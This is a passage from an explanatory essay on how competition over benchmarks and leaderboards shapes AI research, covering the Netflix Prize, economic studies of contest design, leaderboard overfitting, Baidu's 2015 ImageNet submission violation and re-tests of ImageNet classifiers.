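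Campolo presents these ideas as hypotheses and doesn't measure anyone's time horizon. Conference deadlines and short grants could produce the same habits in a field with no leaderboards. He also acknowledges that AI researchers have ambitions far beyond the next benchmark, including building machines more intelligent than people.

*There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, argues that fewer unfashionable ideas survive when a whole field selects work by benchmark scores. It calls this loss an "exaptation tax". In biology, exaptation means that a trait evolved for one use and later became important for another. For example, bones that were once part of the jaw now carry sound in the mammalian ear. Ideas can have similar histories, but only if they survive until someone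 finds the later use.

Their examples come from the history of AI. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, a neural network with a form of memory, in 1997. The field was turning to support vector machines, which did better on the benchmarks of the day, and the LSTM spent years in obscurity before it powered voice assistants. Neural networks for translation also existed in 1997, but didn't beat competing systems until the mid-2010s. A new approach had to compete with systems that had been tuned for years, the same advantage Hooker described.

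All of these ideas survived, however, so we can't tell from them how many others were abandoned. Lotfi and colleagues admit this and compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential. The comparison gives a reason to keep some variety, but doesn't establish how much to give up for it. The low scores were also partly justified. Computers and datasets in 1997 were too small for neural translation to work well, and once it did work, benchmark results helped persuade researchers. If Koch and Peterson are right that benchmarking led to a monoculture, the loss could be larger than these examples suggest.

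The paper's argument about goals that people can't yet define is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on any ideas having been lost. People agree on whether a photograph shows a robin, but scholars have proposed several conflicting definitions of what makes an AI system safe or aligned with human values. If researchers start competing on one safety benchmark, they may make fast progress towards whichever definition somebody turned into a test first.

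Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks and add other routes to success. A conference could score papers once for novelty and once for benchmark performance, then accept the best from each list. It could also choose at random among papers of nearly equal quality. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the work protected this way would fail, so they want the protection to have a time limit.

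### The Netflix Prize

Netflix was still mainly a DVD-by-mail company when it opened its contest on 2 October 2006. It offered $1 million to anyone who could predict how many stots a customer would give a film 10% more accurately than its existing system, Cinematch. Its chief executive, Reed Hastings, had tried to improve the predictions himself. He spent the nights of a skiing holiday writing computer models and "didn't get anywhere", according to Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009).

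The rules, published by Netflix (2006), gave contestants more than 100 million ratings from over 480,000 customers on nearly 18,000 films. Netflix held back the answers for another 2.8 million ratings, which contestants had to predict. The measure was the root mean squared error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √(average of (predicted stars − actual stars)²)

A lower root-mean-square error (RMSE) is better, and squaring the errors gives large mistakes more weight. One prediction that is wrong by two stars adds as much to the total as four that are wrong by one. Predicting each film's average rating for every customer gave an RMSE of about 1.05, and Cinematch scored 0.9525. Netflix's target was 0.8572, which required nearly as large an improvement on Cinematch as Cinematch had made on simple averages.

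To limit gaming, Netflix secretly divided the 2.8 million ratings between the public leaderboard and the final judging, as Kaggle later did. The 2006 rules allowed each team one entry a week, but a contestant wrote in Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* that teams could enter once a day, so Netflix may have relaxed the limit. Each year, Netflix offered a $50,000 Progress Prize for improving on the previous best by at least 1%. Winners had to license their method to Netflix and describe it well enough for others to reproduce it.

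According to an editor's note on Bennett's *Netflix $1 million prize for improving accuracy of movie recommendations* (2006), 8,152 teams from 99 countries signed up in the first week. They had made only 82 valid submissions, but two teams had already beaten Cinematch. Within a month, the leaders were halfway to the target. On the last evening of the first year, three researchers at AT&T Labs refreshed their browsers to see whether a late entry had saved their lead, which had looked safe 36 hours earlier. It had, and their team, BellKor, won the first Progress Prize with an improvement of 8.43%.

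Progress then slowed sharply, and the remaining 1.6 points took nearly two more years. The leading teams got there by merging. Different models make different mistakes, so an average of their predictions is often better than any one of them, and merging with a rival was a quick way to get more models. BellKor combined with two other teams to form BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, which passed 10% in June 2009. The rules then gave everyone else 30 days to beat it. Other competitors merged into a team called The Ensemble and caught up.

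The Netflix Prize closed on 26 July 2009. Netflix (2009) says that the winning entry arrived 24 minutes before the end and that more than 40,000 teams from 186 countries had taken part. The top two teams had the same score on the hidden ratings to four decimal places, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the tie-break because it had submitted first. Its seven members met in person for the first time at the award ceremony.

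### What Netflix did with the entries

Netflix never put the winning system into service. FlowingData's *Why 1m Netflix algorithm never went to production* (2012) quotes the company's explanation. The final entry blended hundreds of models, and when Netflix tested some of the new methods, the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". The company's interests had also moved beyond predicting ratings.

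Netflix did get something for its money, though people often tell this story as if it hadn't. At the award ceremony in September 2009, Netflix said it was already using ideas from the winners of both Progress Prizes. BellKor's 2007 entry combined 107 models. Netflix's engineers picked out the two best, rebuilt them to handle billions of ratings instead of 100 million, and put them into production. Netflix engineers wrote in 2015 that the company was still using algorithms from the contest to predict ratings.

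Together, those two models brought the RMSE down to about 0.88, an improvement of roughly 7.6%. The hundreds of models in the final entry added only about 2.5 points more. The million-dollar prize worked like the staircase that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe. An entry had to reach a 10% improvement to be able to win it, even though Netflix's customers would never have noticed the difference between 9.9% and 10%. The rules also did not penalize complexity, so contestants had an incentive to keep adding models.

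RMSE was also a poor match for the product. It counts correcting a prediction from two stars to one the same as correcting one from four stars to five, but customers mostly look at the films near the top of their recommendations. When Netflix moved to streaming, it could also see what people watched and when they stopped, and star ratings became much less important. The contest kept thousands of people working on a fixed goal for almost three years while the business changed. This fault differs from the short-term thinking that worries Campolo, and a contest with shorter rounds might have avoided it.

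Hooker's complaint only partly applies. No one could say exactly what each of several hundred models contributed to the final score. But winners had to explain their methods, and contestants shared ideas during the competition. One of them, Simon Funk, described his approach online within months of the launch, and many rivals built on it.

Funk's approach was a form of matrix factorisation, one of the two methods that Netflix adopted, and it is the best evidence that a narrow goal can produce a general method. It gives every customer and every film a short list of numbers, which the computer adjusts until they reproduce the known ratings. In the simplest version,

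predicted rating = overall average + (c₁ × f₁) + (c₂ × f₂) + …

where the c's belong to the customer and the f's to the film. If the average is 3.6 stars, a customer with the numbers 1.0 and −0.5 should give a film with 0.8 and −0.2 a rating of 3.6 + 0.8 + 0.1, or 4.5 stars. Nobody has to tell the computer what the numbers mean, though one of them may turn out to separate action films from romances. Since nothing in the method is specific to films, shops and music services could use it too, and it became a standard tool for recommendations.

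Researchers had used related methods before 2006, so the idea didn't come entirely from the Netflix contest, but thousands of people learned early in the contest how well the method worked. Netflix got the two models it used from the first year's winner, and the contest could have ended then if the target had been 8% instead of 10%.

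## The case that the effect depends on the contest's rules

Netflix could have set its target at 8%, capped the number of models in an entry or hidden the leaderboard, and each choice would have changed how contestants spent their time. Economists who study contests focus on choices like these. They think that whether competition helps or harms research depends on the rules, because people respond to the prizes on offer and to what they can see of their rivals. A sponsor who wants more original work or less gaming should therefore be able to get it by changing the rules.

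Economists have tested parts of this view on thousands of contests, and the rules seem to matter. But a rule that helps in one contest can hurt in another, and most of the evidence comes from short contests for money.

### Who thinks and who tunes

Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, use game theory to work out who games a machine-learning contest. They divide contestants' work into two kinds. Creative effort means finding an approach that suits the particular problem, and it pays off more for people with more ability. Mechanistic effort is routine work, such as trying hundreds of settings or plugging in a standard package. It pays off equally for everyone, and AI tools make it pay off more. A contestant's average score is the sum of the two:

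average score = gain from creative effort (depends on ability) + gain from mechanistic effort (depends on AI tools)

The sponsor wants creative effort but sees only the score. Contestants win a prize if they rank high enough, and they gain some reputation from the score itself. Each additional unit of work is more burdensome than the last. Each contestant knows their own ability but not anyone else's.

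To solve the model, Qiu and colleagues first find the easiest mix of the two kinds of effort for reaching each possible score. Each contestant then only has to choose a target score, given what the others are likely to do. In an equilibrium, nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. They prove that there is an equilibrium in which more able contestants aim at least as high as less able ones.

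Qiu and colleagues then compare the contest with a person working alone, for reputation only. Working alone, the least able people do only routine work (tuning), the most able do only creative work and those in between do both. A contest makes everyone aim higher. Able contestants do more creative work, usually along with more tuning. Those below a certain level of ability, who would only tune if working alone, tune more, which the paper calls performance manipulation.

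An invented example shows how the threshold works. The first hour of tuning adds 8 points to anyone's score. The first hour of original work adds 10.5 points for an expert but only 3.5 for a beginner. Each further hour of the same kind of work adds one point less than the last. The first hour of work costs $10 in time and tiredness, the second $20 and the third $30. Both spend each hour on whichever kind of work adds more points, and stop when the next hour would cost more than it brings in.

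Suppose a point on a leaderboard is worth $10 in reputation. In a contest it is worth more, because it also improves the chance of winning a prize. It might be worth $15 if the prizes are spread over many places and $18 if most of the money goes to the top.

| | Beginner: tuning | Beginner: original work | Expert: tuning | Expert: original work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contest ($10 a point) | 4 hours | 0 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours |
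| Spread-out prizes ($15) | 5 hours | 0 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours |
| Top-heavy prizes ($18) | 5 hours | 1 hour | 3 hours | 6 hours |

With spread-out prizes, the beginner only adds an hour of tuning. Top-heavy prizes make a sixth hour worthwhile, and by then more tuning would add only 3 points, so the beginner tries something original. This is why Qiu and colleagues recommend steeper prizes. In their terms, prizes of 6, 4, 3 and 0 are steeper than prizes of 6, 5, 4 and 3, because the drop from each prize to the next is at least as large. They also find that a sponsor should never reward last place.

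But steeper prizes don't reduce the amount of tuning. The beginner still tunes for five hours, and stops counting as a manipulator only because they add an hour of original work. If the harm comes from tuning itself, for example because it overfits the test set, steeper prizes might make things worse. Mechanistic effort also isn't always benchmark gaming in the usual sense, since a well-tuned bird recogniser may really recognise more birds.

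If a new AI tool made every hour of tuning worth 20 points, the expert and the beginner would both do nothing but tune, and their average scores would be the same, so the sponsor could no longer tell them apart by score. Qiu and colleagues prove that, in the model, this always happens once AI tools are good enough, while more able contestants always stand out when the tools are weak. A sponsor can delay the problem by choosing tasks on which routine work brings little progress.

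### Reading contestants' code

Qiu and colleagues checked the model against 28 Kaggle contests held between 2010 and 2021. They had a language model count the creative and mechanistic techniques in each of 1,355 published programs. A technique counted as mechanistic if any data scientist would write the same code as a default first move without knowing anything about the contest, such as taking the logarithm of a variable. Extracting titles such as "Doctor" from passengers' names, to help guess their age and social status, counted as creative.

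The average program had 13.2 mechanistic techniques and 0.9 creative ones. Contestants whom Kaggle ranks as experts used about twice as many creative techniques as the others. When Qiu and colleagues compared people in the same contest, the gap shrank to 0.4 techniques but remained statistically significant. The two groups used about the same number of mechanistic techniques. Experts scored 3.6 points higher on a scale where guessing gets about 50 and perfection gets 100. Among non-experts, each extra creative technique went with a score about 0.9 points higher, and each extra mechanistic one with a score 0.05 points higher.

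These numbers have several weaknesses. Only about 3% of the entries had public code, and people who publish their code may not be typical. Kaggle awards its expert rank for code that other users vote for, so the rank is an imperfect measure of ability. The two kinds of technique are also hard to tell apart. A stronger language model gave the same label to only 63% of the techniques that the first model had labelled "creative", and the researchers used the stronger model's label where the two differed.

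More importantly, the study doesn't compare contestants with people working alone, or top-heavy prizes with flat ones, so it can't show whether contests cause manipulation or whether top-heavy prizes reduce it. Its data do fit the assumption that able people do more original work. The contests also took place before chatbots could write this kind of code, so the data can't be used to test the prediction about AI.

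### A visible score to beat

A sponsor also has to decide whether contestants should see each other's scores during the contest. Rivals who see a high top score might give up, or they might realize they need to work harder.

Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, study this with a model of a research contest. In each round, a contestant can pay for a new attempt of random quality and keep the best attempt so far. Whoever has the best attempt at the end wins the prize. With private feedback, contestants see only their own results. With a leaderboard, they also see the best score in the contest.

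The last round between two people is simple enough to work out by hand. Let v be the prize, c the cost of an attempt and F the chance that a new attempt falls short of the leading score. If the leader rests, the follower should pay for another attempt when

(1 − F) × v > c

The leader has less to gain. If only the follower tries, the leader still wins with probability F. If both try, the leader's chance rises to (1 + F²) / 2, which is an improvement of (1 − F)² / 2. So the leader should try again only when

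((1 − F)² / 2) × v > c

In a contest with a $10 prize, suppose each attempt costs $1 and 70% of attempts fail to beat the leading score. An attempt gives the follower a 30% chance of winning, which is worth $3. An attempt by the leader raises the leader's chance from 70% to 74.5%, which is worth only 45 cents, so the leader should not make one. If more than 90% of attempts fall short of the leading score, the follower should give up too, because the chance of winning is worth less than $1.

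Hudja and colleagues tested the theory on students at Purdue University, who played ten-round contests under both kinds of feedback. First 96 students competed in pairs, and then 172 others in groups of four.

| Average attempts per contest | Private feedback | Live leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Two students, $10 prize | 8.50 | 7.54 |
| Four students, $30 prize | 18.83 | 14.93 |

The leaderboard reduced effort by 11% in pairs and 21% in groups of four. In the pairs, the winning attempts were also worse on average. The results also matched most of the theory's finer predictions. In the last round between two students, when the leading score was fairly high, 39% of the students who were behind paid for another attempt, compared with 6% of those ahead. Students who disliked risk made fewer attempts.

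Hudja and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which their theory predicted that a leaderboard would reduce effort, so their result doesn't show that leaderboards usually do. The same theory predicts the opposite in a long enough contest. Unlike researchers, the students were all equally good at the task and could learn nothing from a failed attempt.

### The same question on Kaggle

Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied 57 Kaggle contests and found that a live leaderboard usually helps. The contests had an average of 894 teams and a prize of about $30,000.

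They first looked at how teams responded when somebody raised the top score noticeably. Over the following days, teams that would finish outside the top ten sent in about 4% fewer entries, while eventual top-ten teams sent in about 5% more. So the leaderboard seems to discourage the weaker teams and encourage the strongest. Since the winner usually comes from the top ten, a sponsor who wants one excellent entry may not mind getting fewer entries from weaker teams.

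All these contests had a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall couldn't compare them with contests that didn't. They built a model of how contestants decide whether to continue, fitted it to each contest, and simulated what would have happened with the leaderboard hidden. On average, showing the leaderboard increased the number of entries by 21% and the best score by 1.7%. Most of the extra entries came from stronger contestants. Without a leaderboard, someone with a good score may stop early because they don't realise a rival is ahead.

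The effect varied a good deal between contests. In about a fifth of them, the model predicted a worse winning score with the leaderboard than without. The leaderboard increased the number of entries most where each entry cost a lot relative to the prize, and where strong contestants' scores varied widely.

Because these results depend on a model, Lemus and Marshall also ran an experiment. They set up 44 otherwise identical Kaggle contests for students at the University of Illinois and randomly chose half to have a public leaderboard. The contests with leaderboards attracted significantly more entries and reached higher top scores. I give this result more weight than the simulated 21%, because it doesn't depend on assumptions about how contestants think.

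The two studies don't really conflict. In the Purdue contests, equally matched students competed for ten rounds, while the contests in the Kaggle data lasted 82 days on average and their contestants differed a lot in skill. A contestant who is behind with weeks left can still catch up, so the leader's high score is less of a reason to quit.

More effort isn't always better, however. Lemus and Marshall estimate that the average entry cost its team about $171 in work, and that in most of the contests the entries together cost more than the prize. The sponsor gets the best entry, while the teams bear the cost of the others. Extra entries also draw more feedback from the same test set, which can make its scores less reliable.

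Which rivals a leaderboard shows may also matter. Leung (2018), in *How do one's peers on a leaderboard affect oneself?*, ran an experiment with more than 1,000 users of MovieLens, a film-recommendation site. Each user saw a leaderboard of 10, 20 or 50 people, ranked by how many films they had rated or tagged. When their peers were more active on average, people in large groups contributed less and people in small groups contributed more. Rating films is very different from doing research, but a research platform could easily run a similar test by showing each team only the rivals near it.

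### When to pay

Netflix paid $50,000 Progress Prizes before awarding its $1 million grand prize. Most Kaggle contests pay only at the end, and Lemus and Marshall (2023) argue in *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* that this wastes money. Early in such a contest, a lead is worth little because rivals have plenty of time to overtake it. A prize for whoever leads at the halfway point gives people a reason to start sooner. But it leaves less money for the final prize, and the higher scores it produces may discourage those who are behind.

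They used a model fitted to the same 57 contests to compare several ways of dividing the money. The best gave one prize to the first team to reach a milestone score and another to the final leader. On average, a well-chosen design of this kind produced equally good winning entries with 52% of the budget. They then ran contests for students in Canada and the United States, in groups of up to five. Some groups competed for a single final prize, while in others 30% of the money went to the first student past a milestone. The gains from the milestone prize were even larger than the model had predicted.

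Other findings conflict with this. Lemus and Marshall themselves mention a laboratory study of two-stage contests in which a single final prize led to 41% more effort than intermediate prizes did. *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2026) finds that the best design resembles a raffle. Contestants in its model work towards a success that arrives at random. The organiser hides all results during an early phase, then announces each success as it happens. Everyone who succeeds gets raffle tickets, and those who succeed early get more.

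Qiu and colleagues recommend top-heavy prizes, which seems to conflict with using a raffle, but the two models have different aims. Ely and colleagues try to get as much total effort as possible from people who either succeed or fail, while Qiu and colleagues focus on the kind of effort people make. The organiser of a real contest would first have to decide whether too little effort or the wrong kind is the worse problem, and couldn't settle that with theory.

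### Adding rivals

A sponsor can also limit how many people enter. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, examined 9,661 software contests and found that adding rivals makes each contestant try less hard, because the chance of winning is smaller, but also makes it more likely that somebody finds an exceptional solution.

If each entrant has a 1% chance of a breakthrough on a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 10% with 10 entrants and 39% with 50. Even if the larger crowd makes everyone try less hard and cuts each person's chance to 0.8%, the chance with 50 entrants is still 33%. On a routine problem that most entrants could solve, the extra people add little and the loss of effort matters more. Boudreau and colleagues found this pattern, with added rivals doing more harm on problems where contestants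 knew roughly what a good solution would look like and more good where they didn't.

People enter contests they expect to do well in, which makes such comparisons difficult. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) avoided much of this problem by studying 755 programming contests that assigned their 2,775 contestants at random. Most contestants did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. That fits the Kaggle data, where a new top score encouraged the eventual top ten and discouraged others. More rivals may therefore help a field that relies on a few outstanding results but harm one that needs many competent people to keep working.

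According to *Teamwork in Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2023), the late mergers in the Netflix Prize were part of a wider pattern in which stronger competitive pressure leads more contestants to form teams. Teamwork improved results overall, though only some of the partnerships were productive.

### Originality and copying

The economist Daniel Gross studied commercial logo contests to see whether competition makes people more original. He used software to measure how much each design resembled the designer's earlier ones. In a 2020 paper, he found that some competition pushed designers to try new ideas instead of adjusting old ones, but heavy competition made them stop entering designs.

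This complicates both of the simple views of leaderboards. A designer with a highly rated logo and no serious rival has little reason to risk a new idea, so competition can discourage small tweaks as well as encourage them. But the sponsor of a logo contest can reward a design for being fresh, while a machine-learning leaderboard rewards originality only if it raises the score, which new methods often fail to do at first.

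Sharing code has a similar trade-off. Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani tested it in a field experiment on a computational-biology problem, published in 2015. When contestants could see and reuse one another's unfinished solutions, they improved existing approaches efficiently but explored fewer new ones. Public code on Kaggle could well have the same two effects. That would support Donoho's view that sharing speeds up progress, but it would also give his critics some reason to worry about everyone building on the same program.

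### Weighting the questions

A leaderboard's operator also decides how much each question counts. Most operators simply take an average. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, work out what they should do if AI companies respond by investing in whatever raises the score. They use a principal-agent model, in which one party sets the rewards and another decides how to work. For a single question and a single company, the best weight is

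weight = w × x / (x + r × s)

Here w is how much society values progress on the question, x is how easily a company can improve on it, s is how much results vary by luck, and r is how much the company dislikes risk. Suppose r = 1 and two unrelated questions both have w = 1 and x = 4. A reliable question with s = 1 should get a weight of 0.8, and a noisy one with s = 4 should get 0.5.

The answer changes when two equally capable companies compete for first place. Each company's effort is then proportional to the gap between the winner's and loser's rewards. Both companies expend this effort, but in the model customers use only the winner's product. Haupt and colleagues find that the formula keeps the same form, except that w is halved and r is replaced by a number that depends on the reward gap and can be negative.

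In the example, a gap of about 7.4 makes that number −0.5. The reliable question's weight is then about 0.57 and the noisy one's is 1, so the order has reversed. This happens because such a large reward makes both companies spend more than the progress is worth, and luck in the results reduces that overspending by weakening the link between effort and winning. A benchmark suited to one developer can therefore be wrong for two rivals, though an operator probably shouldn't take this as advice to write noisy questions.

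Haupt and colleagues also estimated the inputs to the formula for a set of widely used benchmarks. Fine-tuning on worked examples was the cheapest way to improve on half of the questions. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, was the cheapest for only 14%. If every question counts equally, companies have a reason to favour the cheaper improvements. However, the estimates come from small models and take the value of each question from a survey of what workers want AI to do. They show how a plain average might influence companies, but not that any company has changed its behaviour. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) uses leaderboard ratings to examine whether developers have distinct strengths and whether they improve more in categories where they trail their competitors.

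### From contests to careers

Contests are useful to economists because they have a clear start, a clear end and a score for every attempt, all of which research careers lack. Most people in the Kaggle data entered a single contest, usually alone, and could quit at any time. A doctoral student who abandons a benchmark after a year may have nothing to publish. Researchers can also switch to another problem or start a new benchmark, while contestants have to work on the task they are given.

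Money may matter less in research as well. *The Future AI in Healthcare* (2020), an editorial by an organiser of medical-data challenges, reports that in 20 years only one person had asked how large the prize might be. Entrants said they came for early access to data, thesis material or a chance to test themselves against the best groups. These are informal impressions, but if they are typical, changing who gets credit or data might have much more effect than changing the size of a prize.

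The findings about feedback probably carry over better than those about prizes. Researchers who see a rival far ahead have to decide whether to continue, just as contestants do, and those decisions should depend on how much time is left and what another attempt requires. It is less clear that the size of the effects carries over, because a 21% increase in entries over three months is weak evidence of which problems people will choose over ten years.

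A research funder could learn more by experimenting with new shared tasks. It might start 60 with similar budgets and data, and randomly assign 20 to a live public leaderboard, 20 to private scores and 20 to no scores until the end of each year. Within each group, it could offer a single large prize for half of the tasks and divide the money more evenly for the other half. After three years, independent testers would run all the programs on freshly collected data and count how many different approaches teams had tried. They would later check which approaches other researchers had taken up.

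Keeping the groups separate would be difficult, because teams with private scores could publish them and create their own leaderboard. The funder could require participants to keep their scores secret, but that would prevent the open sharing that many researchers consider essential. The funder would also need to record who refused to join, since a rule that improves the work of those who stay may drive others away.

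## Whether rankings on fixed test sets stay reliable under competition

After three years of competition, nobody could be sure what the public scores still measured, so the funder in that experiment would need fresh data. Every static leaderboard has this problem, because the top entry may be the best program or only the one that best fits the test.

Researchers have looked for this damage in image recognition and on Kaggle, and found much less of it than statistics textbooks would suggest. The evidence on language models is worse, mainly because their developers choose the training data.

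### How much luck can add

Suppose 100 teams enter programs that are all equally good, and each would get 80% of questions right in the long run. The test has 1,000 questions, so chance moves each score by a typical amount called the standard error:

standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points

If the scores are independent, the highest of 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above the true value. The winner will therefore score about 83.2% when its true value is 80%, even though nobody has cheated or looked at an earlier score. This gap, called the selection effect, grows slowly with the number of entries and shrinks as the test gets longer.

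| Equally good entries | Winner's excess, 1,000 questions | Winner's excess, 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 100 | 3.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 1,000 | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |
| 10,000 | 4.9 points | 1.5 points |

Whether luck makes the ranking unreliable depends on how much the programs differ in true accuracy. If another team enters a program that is right 85% of the time, it will beat the luckiest of the 100 in more than nine contests out of ten. A program that is right 82% of the time will lose to the luckiest about four times in five, even though it is also better than all its rivals.

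Real entries tend to fail on the same questions, so their scores aren't independent. If the chance errors in any two scores have a correlation of 0.9, the amount by which chance inflates the winner's score on 1,000 questions falls from 3.2 points to 1.0. The same arithmetic applies when a company enters many versions of a model in an arena and publishes only the best.

### Learning from the scores

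Adaptive overfitting can do more damage than luck alone, because teams use their past scores to decide what to try next. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack that requires no skill. On a test of yes-or-no questions, a contestant submits lists of random answers and keeps those that get more than half right, each by a very small margin. The contestant then answers every question by majority vote among these lists, which combines their small advantages into a higher score.

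On a test of 4,000 questions, the attack scores about 55% with 200 random lists of answers and about 60% with 800. Picking the best of 800 random lists would give only 52.5%. With k lists and n questions, the gain from the attack grows in proportion to √(k/n), while the gain from picking the best list grows only as √(log k / n). On new questions, the contestant would still get half right. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack, the leaderboard score kept improving while the score on 8,000 other questions stayed near 50%.

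Their remedy, the Ladder, is a leaderboard that reveals a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Suppose the margin is one point and Birch's team, from the bird contest, has 90.9%. Any entry below 91.9% would get the reply "90.9%", so the team couldn't tell a lucky tweak from a harmful one. Its displayed score could rise at most nine more times, however many entries it made, so the team could learn very little about the test set.

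Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error is at most proportional to the cube root of (log k)/n, where k is the number of entries and n is the number of test examples. If the number of entries rises from 100 to 10,000, the possible error on an ordinary leaderboard grows tenfold, but the limit on the Ladder's error rises by only about a quarter. They also reran a Kaggle contest on judging photographs, with 1,785 entries from 200 teams, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, and the rankings hardly changed.

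That contest had little overfitting to begin with, so it mostly showed that the Ladder does no harm. It also showed that a higher place may not mean a significantly better entry. Blum and Hardt compared the ten highest entries on the public leaderboard using the private data. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that the first entry differed significantly from only two of the other nine.

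The Ladder is weaker against a team with many accounts because each account gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee for that case, but the number of test questions required grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so 30 accounts would require about 30 times as many questions as one account would.

### Baidu's 30 accounts

ImageNet's test server had a limit of two submissions a week. According to ImageNet (2015), a team from Baidu, the Chinese search company, used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 of those submissions in one five-day period in March.

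The organisers explained that the extra submissions meant Baidu's team could pick whichever of many similar versions happened to score best, and could use the test data to decide which methods to develop further. They told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked it to stay out of the challenge for 12 months.

Baidu at first called it an "honest mistake", as Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. After an internal inquiry, the company announced in June that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and that it had dismissed him. The team leader, Ren Wu, denied cheating. He argued in AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015) that the limit applied to each person, so a team of five could have submitted about 260 times. He admitted that the team had twice made more than ten submissions in a week.

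Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. Because the test had 100,000 images, picking the best of many entries would improve the result only slightly through luck. The best of 200 equally good, independent entries would look about 0.18 points better than it was, but the best of the 48 permitted entries would already have looked 0.15 points better. The extra entries therefore added perhaps 0.03 points through luck, a small part of Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google. If breaking the limit gave Baidu a larger advantage, it must have come from using the scores to adjust later entries.

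The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence made a similar distinction in *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport* (2015). He thought that looking too often to learn about a model was very different from looking to game the contest, and suggested analysing the organisers' full submission record to find out which had happened. He also thought the press had exaggerated the affair, since other researchers had spotted the problem within three weeks.

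### New photographs, old order

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether years of competition had made ImageNet and CIFAR-10 unreliable as tests. They built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in the same period as the originals, and paid online workers to check the labels using the original instructions. They then ran dozens of published models on the new images.

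Every model's accuracy fell, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But their ranking barely changed, as some of the ImageNet results show.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original place | New place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
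| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The drop could have had three causes:

drop in accuracy = overfitting to the old test + harder new images + chance

Chance could explain only about one point, because the new ImageNet test had 10,000 images. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. Researchers had developed the newer models after more years of tuning on the old test, so overfitting should have made their scores fall further. In fact they fell less. On CIFAR-10 the results closely fitted a straight line:

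new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

A model that improved from 90% to 95% on the old test improved by about 8.5 points on the new one. The new images were probably just harder. When Recht and colleagues built a test from only the easiest images they had collected, the ImageNet scores returned almost to their original level.

This matches Hardt's claim that rankings carry over to new data even when scores don't. The exceptions were near the top of the ranking, where PNASNet and NASNet had been only 0.4 points apart. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, even the relative size of each model's improvement over its predecessors carried over in the ImageNot experiment.

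Kaggle allows a cleaner test because it normally splits each test set at random, so the private part should be as hard as the public one. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 contests. Among the 34 that used plain accuracy, the two scores matched closely in all but one, where the organisers hadn't split the data randomly. Among the top tenth of entries, gaps were often larger than chance would produce, but usually under one percentage point. The two exceptions were a contest with only 90 questions in its public test and one that drew all its data from seven people.

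Large test sets explain some of this. The busiest of the 34 contests had 35,247 entries, but its public test had almost 250,000 questions. Even if all the entries had been independent and equally good, the luckiest would have scored only about 0.4 points too high. Another reason, Blum and Hardt suggest, is that a researcher who keeps only changes that clearly beat the previous best is in effect running the Ladder by hand.

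Kaggle contestants also know that prizes depend on their scores on a hidden test set, so they have a good reason not to overfit the public one. Researchers who publish results on a fixed benchmark don't have this reason, which makes the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results more surprising than the Kaggle results.

### Preparing for the type of question

Everyone who entered ImageNet could train on the same labelled photographs, but developers of language models choose their own training data, and their choices can distort a ranking. If the data contain the test questions, a problem known as contamination, a model can repeat answers from its training data. A model can also do well because it was trained on the same type of question, which breaks no rules.

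In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how practice on similar questions affected 56 models' scores on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, those released after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant.

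To test this explanation, the researchers trained only one group of older models on the practice material. Those models scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than otherwise identical models, and the gap disappeared once the other models were trained on the material too.

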